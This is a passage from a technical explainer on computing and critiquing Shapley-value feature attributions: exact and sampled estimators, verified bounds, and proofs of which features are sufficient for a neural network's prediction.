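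People also tend to favour necessary causes. Kumar and colleagues describe a beetle that grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. With both mutations present, the temperature is necessary but neither mutation is. Relative to a baseline with all three absent, the temperature does get the largest Shapley value, 2/3, while each mutation gets 1/6. But a reader can't tell from 1/6 that removing one mutation would change nothing. The same problem occurs in the running example, where x2 scores 0.25 although setting it to 0 leaves the output at 1.

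### What averaging hides

A Shapley value combines a feature's own effect with its share of every interaction, so very different games can have the same scores. All three of these, with v(∅) = 0, give 0.75 and 0.25:

| Game | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| No interaction | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 works only with x1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |

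The joint effect of features i and j, when the features in T are already present, is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

Interaction indices score pairs or larger groups of features as well as single features, which is useful when the output depends on a match between features. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives the example of SigLIP-2, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. Scores for separate words and image patches can't show which word goes with which patch.

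With more than two features, there is no longer a single natural answer. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain that the obvious extensions of the four axioms allow many different indices, so each proposal adds a rule of its own. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, and the analyst scores only single features and pairs:

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
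|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley interaction index, from 1999, averages the joint effect over coalitions and leaves the single-feature scores unchanged. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes this as giving up efficiency, and in this example the scores total 2.5 instead of 1. n-Shapley values restore the total by adjusting the single-feature scores. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each feature only what it adds on its own and assigns all higher-order effects to the largest groups being scored. Tsai and colleagues think this favours those groups too much.

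Faith-Shap uses a weighted fit to choose the scores whose sums best match the coalition values, and it requires an exact match for the empty and full coalitions. In this example it predicts −1/6 with one feature present and 1/6 with two, but both true values are 0. Each feature therefore gets a negative score, even though adding a feature never lowers the output. Scoring the group of three as well would remove the problem, but the number of groups grows quickly with their size.

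Two features can interact in different ways and still have the same correct interaction score. In the running example, the joint effect is −0.5 because x2 adds nothing once x1 is present. If the coalition values were v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0.25 and v({1, 2}) = 0.75, the joint effect would also be −0.5, but x2 would raise the output on its own and lower it when x1 is present. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) proposes a taxonomy that distinguishes redundancy from such reversals and from gating, where one feature controls whether another has any effect.

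## Computing Shapley values exactly, within bounds or by sampling

The value function v determines every Shapley value, but computing them exactly can take an enormous number of network runs. With n features there are 2^n coalitions. The running example needs four values of v, a table with 20 columns needs about a million, and an image divided into 64 patches needs 1.8 × 10^19. At a million network runs per second, that image would take about 585,000 years. If absent features take their values from 100 background records, each coalition needs 100 runs instead of one.

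### Which models have a shortcut

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov et al., 2020) proves that when the features are independent, computing the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction follows from completeness, because subtracting their sum from f(x) gives the average output.

For the other direction, suppose every feature is yes/no, and let Vk be the total value of all coalitions of k features. Now raise each feature's probability of matching the input from p to (p + z)/(1 + z). Then

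V0 + zV1 + … + z^n Vn = (1 + z)^n × average output under the new probabilities

Using n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which determine every Vk. In the running example, the baseline (0, 0) means p = 0, and z = 1 makes each feature present half the time. The average over the four coalitions is 0.625, and 4 × 0.625 = 2.5, which equals V0 + V1 + V2 = 0 + 1.5 + 1. The Shapley formula weights coalitions only by their size, so feature i can be scored by finding these totals for the other features twice, once with feature i at its input value and once with it at its other value.

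The average output is easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. For logistic regression and networks with sigmoid units, computing it is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. For logistic regression, this result applies to the probability. Shapley values for the log-odds are still easy to compute because the log-odds are linear.

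*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) works out how the difficulty of computing Shapley values changes with the value function. In this table, dependent features follow a hidden Markov model, a family of distributions that includes the empirical distribution of any finite dataset.

| What the scores explain | Independent features | Dependent features, baseline or marginal values | Dependent features, conditional values |
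|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, a decision tree or a sum of trees | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | #P-hard |
| The class that wins a vote among trees | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| A network with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

A random forest belongs in the first row if the analyst is explaining its average score, and in the second if they are explaining the winning class. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that conditional Shapley values can be hard to compute even for a model that returns the value of one feature.

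*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) studies models written as logical circuits, again with independent features. Shapley values can be computed exactly in polynomial time if the inputs to each AND gate share no features and the inputs to each OR gate are never true together. Dropping either condition makes the problem #P-hard. For formulas that are an OR of ANDs, the paper also proves, under standard assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a small relative error or even reliably tell which of two features has the higher score. Sampling is still possible because it aims for a small absolute error, but it may fail to separate two scores that are nearly equal.

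These results concern the worst case in each class, so a particular network may still be easy. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) studies what makes the problem hard for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. The problem remains NP-hard when the number of layers is fixed. It takes polynomial time when the number of units per layer is fixed, although the exponent can grow with that number.

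### Exact values for trees

A small decision tree can reproduce the four coalition values of the running example. If x1 is present, the output is 1. If x1 is absent, the output is 0.5 when x2 is present and 0 when it isn't.

Each leaf can be treated as a separate game. Suppose a leaf outputs c, and an input reaches it only if p particular features are present and q others are absent. Each of the p features then gets c × (p − 1)! × q!/(p + q)!, and each of the q features gets −c × p! × (q − 1)!/(p + q)!. The factor multiplying c or −c is the probability that, when features are added in random order, adding that feature moves the input into the leaf (for the p features) or out of it (for the q features).

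The leaf with output 1 contributes 1 to x1's score. The leaf with output 0.5 contributes 0.25 to x2's score and −0.25 to x1's. The totals are 0.75 for x1 and 0.25 for x2, as before. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of coalitions. Because Shapley values are additive, the method also works for sums of trees.

TreeSHAP uses this kind of shortcut to compute baseline or marginal values without sampling error. Its original version was meant to compute conditional values, using the tree to estimate the data distribution. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that this version does not always compute them correctly, and that the problem it was designed to solve is #P-hard.

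### Sampling orders

For other models, the simplest estimator draws random orders of the features and averages what each feature adds. One order needs n + 1 values of v. In the running example, x1 adds either 1 or 0.5, so its estimate from m orders has a standard error of 0.25/√m, or 0.025 with 100 orders.

This method has an error bound if the analyst knows a range that contains all of a feature's contributions. If the range has width R, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ after

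m ≥ R² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

orders. For x1, R is 0.5, so 185 orders are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability. For a network, bound propagation can supply R.

Without a known range, the analyst has to rely on the standard error, which can mislead when contributions are rare but large. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if ten features are all present, and 0 otherwise. Each feature's score is 0.1, because it comes last in a tenth of all orders and adds 1 only then. In 20 random orders, a given feature has a 12% chance of never coming last, in which case its estimated score and standard error are both zero.

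### KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP

KernelSHAP uses each coalition to inform the scores of all the features at once. It chooses φ1, …, φn to minimise

Σ w(S) × (v(∅) + Σ φi − v(S))², with w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

The outer sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and full ones, the inner sum runs over the features in S, and C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The scores must also satisfy completeness. With all coalitions included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. In the running example, the method minimises (φ1 − 1)² + (φ2 − 0.5)², with equal weights, subject to φ1 + φ2 = 1. The two targets sum to 1.5, so each score is 0.25 below its target, giving φ1 = 0.75 and φ2 = 0.25.

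In practice KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probability proportional to w(S) and fits the regression to the sample. A sample containing only {1} would give scores of (1, 0). These also add up to 1, so checking completeness can't show that there were too few samples.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, propose a better test. While KernelSHAP runs, the analyst also measures the spread of separate estimates from smaller batches. In their experiments, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the spread of the small-batch estimates predicts the spread of the full estimate. They suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the largest standard deviation is 5% of the gap after 1,000 samples, reaching 1% should take about 25,000 samples in total. The method gives approximate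 confidence intervals but no guarantee, and two features whose scores differ by less than 1% of the gap may still be ranked in the wrong order.

Covert and Lee also recommend sampling each coalition together with its complement, the set of features it leaves out. In the running example, {1} and {2} are complements, so one pair gives the exact answer. Across four datasets, pairing made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average. They built a version of KernelSHAP that is provably unbiased, but without pairing, it needed between 90 and 17,000 times as many samples as the paired original. The original's bias was negligible in their tests, though they could not prove that it always is.

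*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduces LeverageSHAP, which keeps KernelSHAP's regression but changes how often it samples each coalition. It chooses a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then picks a coalition of that size at random. With ten features, each size gets 11% of the samples, whereas KernelSHAP gives 20% to single features and 7% to groups of five. LeverageSHAP then reweights the samples so that the regression still estimates the Shapley values.

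Musco and Witter prove that a number of samples on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) is enough, with probability 1 − δ, for

squared error of the scores ≤ ε × γ × sum of the squared true scores

Here γ measures how far the best additive fit is from the coalition values. It is 0 for a game with no interactions and 1 in the running example. An analyst usually can't calculate the right-hand side, because γ and the true scores both depend on all 2^n coalitions. The theorem shows how the number of samples needed grows, but doesn't provide an error bar for a particular explanation. The released code fixes how many coalitions of each size it samples, and the proof doesn't strictly cover this variant. Musco and Witter report that Tyler Chen and colleagues proved similar guarantees for KernelSHAP in 2025.

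Musco and Witter measured the actual errors on tree models, for which TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values. With 10n samples on the Communities dataset, the average squared error relative to the squared scores was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in the SHAP library and 0.014 for LeverageSHAP. Even the last figure corresponds to an error of about 12% of the overall size of the scores. Across eight datasets, LeverageSHAP roughly halved the error of the optimised KernelSHAP.

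### DeepSHAP and FastSHAP

DeepSHAP applies DeepLIFT's rules with each background record as the baseline and averages the results. It is fast but has no general error bound. In the running example with baseline (0, 0), it gives 2/3 and 1/3 instead of the exact Shapley values, 3/4 and 1/4. More background records can't remove this kind of error, because it comes from DeepLIFT's rules and not from sampling.

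*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to output the scores directly, using KernelSHAP's regression error as the training loss. After training, each explanation takes a single pass through this network. But low average error in training doesn't bound the error on individual inputs, especially unusual ones. A practical way to check either method is to run a slower estimator to convergence on a few inputs and compare the scores.

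### Guaranteed bounds with Verified SHAP

*Verified SHAP*, by Boetius and colleagues, avoids both sampling and listing every coalition. Its algorithm, VeriSHAP, groups coalitions into branches and bounds a feature's contribution over a whole branch at once. To score feature i:

1. Start with one branch that contains every coalition without feature i.
2. Bound the contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over each branch. Each undecided feature can lie anywhere between its baseline value and its input value, so bound propagation covers every coalition in the branch.
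3. Multiply each branch's lower and upper limits by the branch's weight, and add them up. The totals are guaranteed limits on the Shapley value.
4. If the limits are too far apart, pick the branch with the largest product of weight and gap. Split it on another feature, so that one new branch includes that feature and the other excludes it.
5. Return to step 2.

If a branch has s decided features and includes r of them, its weight is

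r! × (s − r)! / (s + 1)!

This is the probability that, in a random order, the r included features come before feature i and the excluded ones come after it. The closed formula avoids adding up the coalition weights one by one, which would again take exponential time.

In the running example, the calculation for x1 starts with x2 undecided, anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Without x1, the hidden sum 1 − x2 lies in [0.5, 1], so f lies in [0, 0.5]. With x1 present, the hidden sum is never positive, so f is exactly 1. The contribution of x1 therefore lies between 1 − 0.5 and 1 − 0. The only branch has weight 1, so the first bounds on the Shapley value are [0.5, 1].

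The next step splits on x2. The contribution is exactly 1 if the coalition excludes x2 and exactly 0.5 if it includes x2. Each branch has weight 1/2, so the lower and upper bounds both become 0.75.

The first bounds are enough to prove, before any split, that x2 can't outrank x1. The two scores add up to 1, so if x1 scores at least 0.5, x2 scores at most 0.5.

In the worst case, the algorithm keeps splitting until each branch contains one coalition. It saves time when a feature's contribution is constant over a large branch. For example, take 30 non-negative features and f = min(1, x1 + … + x30). Once a coalition includes a feature equal to 1, adding another feature doesn't change the output, so the half of coalitions that include that feature need no further splitting. For a linear model, every contribution is constant, and linear bounds give the exact scores in the first step.

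### What Verified SHAP achieved

Boetius and colleagues computed exact scores for an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches. This took 34 seconds, and the main pattern was visible after 25 seconds. They used a baseline of zeros. The algorithm was fast because the value function was constant across many coalitions, probably partly because many patches of a digit image are entirely black, so replacing them with zeros changes nothing.

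The experiments on tabular data used 100 background records and compared VeriSHAP with an optimised program that enumerates every coalition. The table shows median times over ten inputs. The "within" columns give the time needed to guarantee that the exact score differed from the midpoint of the bounds by at most the stated percentage of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
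|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | Out of memory | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Automobile | 25 | Out of memory | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | Out of memory | 49 s | 322 s | Not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | Out of memory | 269 s | Not reached | Not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | Out of memory | 13 s | Not reached | Not reached |

Enumeration was faster up to 2^20 coalitions but ran out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP computed exact values for up to 2^25 coalitions and looser bounds for up to 2^60. If 60 scores add up to roughly the network's output, the average score is less than 2% of it, so bounds with a margin of 10% either way may single out only the most important features.

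VeriSHAP found no tight bounds on three more datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features. One of those networks had only two hidden layers of four units, so even a small network can be hard to bound. On the mushroom data, the running time grew only linearly with the number of parameters. The width of the first bounds is a better early sign than network size that a case is likely to be slow, because it correlated strongly with the number of branches needed later.

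The exact scores also allowed tests of estimators on networks with more features than before. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as it had been on tree models. TreeMSR, which fits trees to sampled coalition values and then corrects the result by sampling, was accurate on some datasets and inaccurate on others. Earlier tests on tree models had not revealed this inconsistency, perhaps because they suited an estimator that fits trees.

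A single run of an estimator was much faster than VeriSHAP but gave no indication of its error. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to measure the spread took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, while VeriSHAP computed the exact scores in 25 seconds. On a dataset of credit defaults, the repetitions took 123 seconds and VeriSHAP took 133. Within the available memory, neither KernelSHAP nor TreeMSR matched VeriSHAP's accuracy.

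### The errors that remain in an exact score

Exact computation removes only numerical error, so the scores still depend on the value function, which, in Sarpong and Commey's view, is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley attribution.

Sampling the background records adds a separate error. If an analyst draws 100 records at random from a large population, their average output has a standard error of a tenth of the output's standard deviation. A score can therefore be exact for those 100 records and still differ from the score for the whole population. Repeating the calculation with a second set of records shows how large this difference might be.

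### Long prompts

A prompt of 500 tokens has about 10^150 coalitions. *SPEX* (2025) makes the problem manageable by assuming that the output depends mainly on a small number of token groups. It writes the value function as a sum with one term for each set of tokens T:

v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|

The numbers F(T) are Fourier coefficients. In the running example they are 0.625 for the empty set, −0.375 for {1}, −0.125 for {2} and −0.125 for {1, 2}. If nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, an algorithm can recover the large ones from far fewer masked prompts than there are coalitions.

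The Shapley values then follow directly:

φi = −2 × Σ F(T)/|T|, over the sets T that contain i and have an odd number of members

A set with an even number of members contributes nothing. Its term has the same value for the empty and full coalitions, so its members' shares sum to zero, and those shares are equal because the members are interchangeable. Here the formula gives −2 × (−0.375) = 0.75 for x1 and 0.25 for x2.

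The evidence for sparsity is experimental. *ProxySPEX* (2025) tested it on sentiment classification with 256 to 512 features and on image captioning with 60 to 85. The researchers ran SPEX until it explained more than 90% of the variance in the model's outputs, then kept only the largest coefficients. About 200 were often enough to predict the outputs roughly as well as a much larger set. Because the runs continued until SPEX passed 90%, they don't show how often it would do so on a new prompt. SPEX also has no error bound, as its developers left the theoretical analysis for later.

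Predicting the outputs well doesn't guarantee accurate Shapley values either. If masks keep each of 512 tokens with probability one half, more than 99% of them keep between 220 and 290 tokens, while Shapley values give every coalition size equal weight. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.5 if token 1 is present and by another 0.5 if 20 particular tokens, including token 1, are all present. Random masks almost never keep all 20, so a sparse fit that includes only the first effect still explains nearly all the variance in the output. It gives token 1 a score of 0.5 and the other 19 tokens zero, although the true scores are 0.525 and 0.025 each. Checking completeness reveals this error, because the fitted scores add up to 0.5 while the output changes by 1. This takes only two runs of the model, one with the full prompt and one with every token masked.

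## Proving which features are enough for a prediction

Even an exact Shapley value is an average, so it can't show whether a prediction would stay the same if some features were fixed and the others changed. A verifier can determine this by checking every input in a chosen set. The result is a set of features instead of a list of scores, with a proof that fixing those features keeps the prediction the same for all the inputs checked.

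### Sufficient, contrastive and relevant features

The analyst first chooses a domain, the set of inputs that count as possible, and decides what counts as the same prediction. A set of features is sufficient if every input in the domain that matches x on those features gets the same prediction as x. Some papers call such a set a weak abductive explanation. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. A set is contrastive if changing only the features in it can change the prediction, and a contrastive set is minimal if no smaller part of it is contrastive.

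In the running example, min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 0.5), let the domain be the unit square and require the output to stay at 1. Holding x1 at 1 guarantees this for every value of x2. Holding only x2 at 0.5 does not, because the output drops to 0.5 when x1 is 0. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x1}, and x2 is irrelevant. The Shapley value of x2 with baseline (0, 0) is still 0.25, because it also counts what x2 adds when x1 is absent.

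| Model and input | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 0.5) | {x1} | {x1} |
| min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) | {x1} and {x2} | {x1, x2} |
| min(x1, x2) at (1, 1) | {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |

Every sufficient set shares a feature with every contrastive set. Otherwise, changing only the contrastive features could change the prediction while the sufficient features stayed fixed, which contradicts the definition of sufficiency. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every contrastive set, and the minimal contrastive sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every sufficient set. So a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set.

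Relevance also depends on the domain. Suppose each feature of the running example can change by at most ε and must stay in the unit square:

| Largest change ε | Minimal sufficient sets | Is x2 relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | The empty set | No |
| Above 0.25, up to 0.5 | {x1} and {x2} | Yes |
| Above 0.5 | {x1} | No |

For small changes, the output stays at 1 even if neither feature is held fixed. For medium changes, fixing either feature is enough to keep it at 1, but for large changes it has to be x1. Which features are sufficient also depends on what counts as "the same prediction". If the output only had to stay at 0.5 or above, {x2} would be sufficient over the whole square.

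### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a minimal sufficient set is a deletion algorithm:

1. Start with all the features held at their values, which is always sufficient.
2. Pick a feature and ask a verifier whether the prediction can change if that feature is free too.
3. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the feature free. Otherwise, hold it again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

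The algorithm needs only one pass, because a feature it couldn't free early on can't become free later, when at least as many other features are free to change. If the verifier runs out of time on a query, the algorithm keeps the feature, so the final set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

The order in which features are tried can change the result. With ε = 0.4 in the running example, trying to remove x1 first gives {x2}, and trying to remove x2 first gives {x1}. The order can also change the size of the set. Take a model that outputs 1 if x1 = 1 or if x2 and x3 are both 1, at the input (1, 1, 1). Trying to remove x1 first gives {x2, x3}, while trying to remove x2 first gives {x1}. Both sets are minimal, but only {x1} is the smallest.

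*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is unsound to save time by testing each feature separately and then freeing all those that pass. In the running example at (1, 1), both features would pass, but only one of them can safely be freed.

### The cost of finding the smallest set

Answering each verifier query is NP-hard for neural networks, and the deletion algorithm needs one query per feature. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still, because it requires searching over sets and, for each set, searching over inputs to check that no change to the features outside the set alters the prediction.

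Refaeli and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Barceló and colleagues that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks, which places it a level above NP. Under standard assumptions, solving it therefore takes exponentially many verification queries in the worst case.

Minimal sets are easier to find for other models. Marques-Silva's talk on logic-based explanation, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), lists decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers among the models for which finding one minimal set takes polynomial time. For random forests and boosted trees, the problem is hard in theory, but existing methods solve it efficiently in practice.

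### VeriX and FAME

VeriX, published in 2023, runs the deletion algorithm on image classifiers, first trying to free the pixels that affect the output least. It can take more than ten minutes per digit, as the comparison with ViTaX showed. Its successor, VeriX+, needs fewer queries because it splits the pixels into batches and uses binary search to find those it can free together.

FAME avoids choosing an order in advance. It also replaces most of the exact verification with linear bounds, which are faster to compute:

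1. Compute a linear upper limit on each rival class's logit minus the predicted class's logit.
2. Use its coefficients to work out how much each feature, if free, could raise that limit. This is the feature's cost.
3. Free the cheapest features, as long as the limit plus their total cost stays at or below zero for every rival.
4. Recompute the bounds on a smaller domain, where only the freed features and at most m others can change at once. Repeat until no more features come free.
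5. Test the remaining features one at a time.

Adding up how much each feature can raise the limit accounts for their combined effect, so it is safe to free several at once. But loose bounds can prevent any features from being freed. If the running example's output is the predicted class's logit and the rival's logit is 0.75, the linear upper limit on the rival's logit minus the predicted class's is 0.75 − (x1 + x2)/2 over the whole unit square. At (1, 0.5) this limit is already 0, and freeing x2 would add 0.25, so neither feature can be freed. If only x2 can change, the hidden unit stays inactive, the limit is exactly −0.25, and x2 can be freed.

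Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on small networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs. The fully connected networks had two hidden layers of ten units. Digit pixels could change by up to 0.05 and traffic-sign pixels by up to 0.01.

| Network | VeriX+: size, time | FAME: size, time | FAME, then VeriX+: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280, 14 s | 225, 9 s | 224, 14 s |
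| Digits, convolutional | 160, 57 s | 122, 6 s | 114, 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313, 56 s | 333, 5 s | 333, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338, 185 s | 322, 7 s | 322, 138 s |

FAME's sets are minimal only relative to its bounds, so a stronger verifier might remove more features from them. They were still smaller than the sets from VeriX+ on three of the four networks, which can happen because VeriX+ finds a minimal set but not necessarily the smallest one.

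FAME also produced results for a residual network with five convolutional layers that classifies small colour photographs, where VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. A single round of freeing released only about 6 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeating it on smaller domains released 476 on average and took 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics card. The full procedure ends with a step that can only free more pixels, yet its reported average is 241 freed pixels, so the two figures may cover different images. By either figure, the explanation still contains more than half the image, which is too much for a person to read as a reason. It is this large even though the perturbations were only 2/255 per pixel.

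### Networks that add up small parts

The smallest set is much easier to find for a neural additive model, which adds up the outputs of separate small networks, one per feature. Suppose the model predicts "yes" when the total is at least zero. For each feature, let the drop be the most its network's output can fall from its value at x as the feature varies within the domain. A group of features can vary without changing a "yes" prediction if their drops add up to no more than the total at x.

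To free as many features as possible, the analyst starts with those that have the smallest losses. If the total allowed loss is 1.0 and the features have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the first three add up to 0.9 and can all vary, so the fourth feature alone is enough for the prediction. Freeing the fourth feature first would leave only 0.1, which is too little to free any of the others, so the set would contain three features.

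In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use a verifier to bound the loss for each feature, tightening the bounds only until they can rank the features. This step handles each small network separately, so it can run in parallel. A binary search along the ranking then finds the smallest set of features that is enough for the prediction, and the number of queries to the whole model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

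| Dataset | New method: size, time | Deletion, least sensitive first: size, time |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0, 36 s | 16.3, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8, 133 s | 3.8, 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6, 318 s | 9.5, 250 s |

On the loan data, the new method was slower but found smaller sets. Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only 5 to 7 seconds and gave smaller sets, but only 31% of them were sufficient on the credit data and 25% on the loan data, because sampling can miss a narrow dip between samples that reverses the prediction.

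Refaeli and colleagues include interactions by allowing parts that depend on several features. They prove that this makes finding the smallest set Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if the number of features per part is limited to a constant, and they offer two workarounds.

One approach is to require strong sufficiency, which means the prediction must stay the same even if a free feature takes different values in different parts. For example, suppose two parts share a free feature x2. They contribute −2 and 3 when x2 = 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 = 1. The total is always 1, so the prediction can't change. But strong sufficiency also allows x2 = 0 in the first part and x2 = 1 in the second, which gives −4, so x2 must be held fixed. Strongly sufficient sets are always sufficient, but they can be larger than necessary. This method gave the smallest average sets on only four of nine datasets, though it was faster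 than both versions of the deletion algorithm on eight.

The second way is to train a model whose parts overlap so little that they form small separate groups. Refaeli and colleagues treat each group as one part, so no free feature appears in more than one part and the method finds the smallest sufficient set for the original model. Its sets were smaller on average on all nine datasets. For the home-equity loans, the average set contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the two deletion orders. But the groups must stay small. On bicycle-rental data, allowing up to four features per part instead of two raised accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930 but made it much harder for the algorithm to finish.

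### Stability guarantees by smoothing

For larger models, researchers have relaxed the guarantee. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, keep the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. They call the selection stable if the predicted class stays the same when any of the other features are restored. A weaker version requires this only when at most r features are restored.

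To prove this weaker version without trying every combination, they change the classifier. The smoothed classifier keeps each selected feature with probability λ, drops it otherwise, and averages the resulting class probabilities. Switching on one more feature makes a difference only when that feature is kept, so it can change each average by at most λ. If the leading class is ahead by g, adding r features can't change the prediction as long as

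2λr < g

With a lead of 0.6 and λ = 1/8, the guarantee covers any two extra features. A smaller λ extends the guarantee to more features, but the classifier then receives fewer features and may become less accurate. The proof applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how often the prediction stays the same when they switch on up to r extra features chosen at random. This works on the original classifier. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 random choices are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.05 with 95% probability. But the rate can be high even when a single feature would reverse the prediction. If 1 of 100 unselected features does so, adding one feature at random still leaves the prediction unchanged about 99% of the time.

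Both kinds of stability concern features that are either on or off. A sufficient set also guarantees that the prediction stays the same when the other features take values in between, if the domain includes those values.

### The case against SHAP scores

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, argue that SHAP scores can mislead people about which features matter. In their example, a decision tree predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. It predicts 1 for every honours student and 0 for other students who don't study arts. For non-honours arts students, it predicts 4 if they come from a non-urban home and 7 if they come from an urban one.

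The student is an honours student from an urban home who studies science. Honours status alone is sufficient for the prediction of 1, and the other two features are irrelevant. The first row below gives the SHAP scores when all inputs are equally likely. The second row gives the scores for a tree that predicts 2 and 3 activities instead of 4 and 7.

| Predictions for arts students without honours | Score of honours | Score of urban home | Score of subject |
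|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 0 | 0.083 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.278 | 0.028 | −0.222 |

The two trees treat honours students identically, yet in the first tree the deciding feature scores zero.

The same researchers examined every Boolean function of four variables to see how common such conflicts are. Marques-Silva's talk reports the percentage of functions in which each problem occurs for at least one of the 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score in 99.7% of the functions, outranks a relevant one in 61.7%, and has the highest score of all in 1.9%. But irrelevant features outrank relevant ones in at most about 10% of all combinations of function and input.

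One objection to the student example is that it averages class labels as if they were quantities. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, therefore give examples whose outputs are real numbers. The simplest has two yes/no features and a number α other than zero:

| x1 | x2 | Output | Output if α = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α | 1.5 |
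| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), holding x1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so {x1} is the only minimal sufficient set. With all four inputs equally likely, the coalition values are v(∅) = 1 − α, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1 + α and v({1, 2}) = 1. The Shapley values are therefore:

score of x1 = ½ × [1 − (1 − α)] + ½ × [1 − (1 + α)] = 0

score of x2 = ½ × [(1 + α) − (1 − α)] + ½ × [1 − 1] = α

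Fixing x1 raises the average output by α if x2 is unknown and lowers it by α if x2 is known, so the two effects cancel. The model can be designed to give x2 an arbitrarily large score. Smoothness doesn't prevent this, since Marques-Silva constructs a Lipschitz continuous version with the same scores.

### The proposed repair, nuSHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues don't object to the Shapley formula, only to the value function. Their alternative, nuSHAP, replaces the average output with a yes/no test:

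v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise

A feature gets credit whenever adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. This resembles the Shapley–Shubik index of 1954, which measures how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the two-feature model, only {1} and {1, 2} are sufficient, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. The scores are the same for the running example at (1, 0.5) over the unit square.

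An irrelevant feature always scores zero, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. If a set S is sufficient with the feature added, the enlarged set contains a minimal sufficient set. That minimal set can't include the irrelevant feature, so S was already sufficient. A relevant feature always scores above zero, because it completes at least one minimal sufficient set.

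However, nuSHAP discards the size and direction of a feature's effect. Its scores are never negative and add up to 1, or to 0 if the empty set is sufficient. They therefore don't satisfy completeness for the model's output and can't be used to divide up an insurance premium.

In the 2026 talk, Marques-Silva describes an intermediate repair that uses the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S are fixed. In the two-feature model, it gives x1 a score of 0.5 and x2 a score of 0. This repair removes the problems caused by the numerical values of classes, but the conflicts for Boolean classifiers remain.

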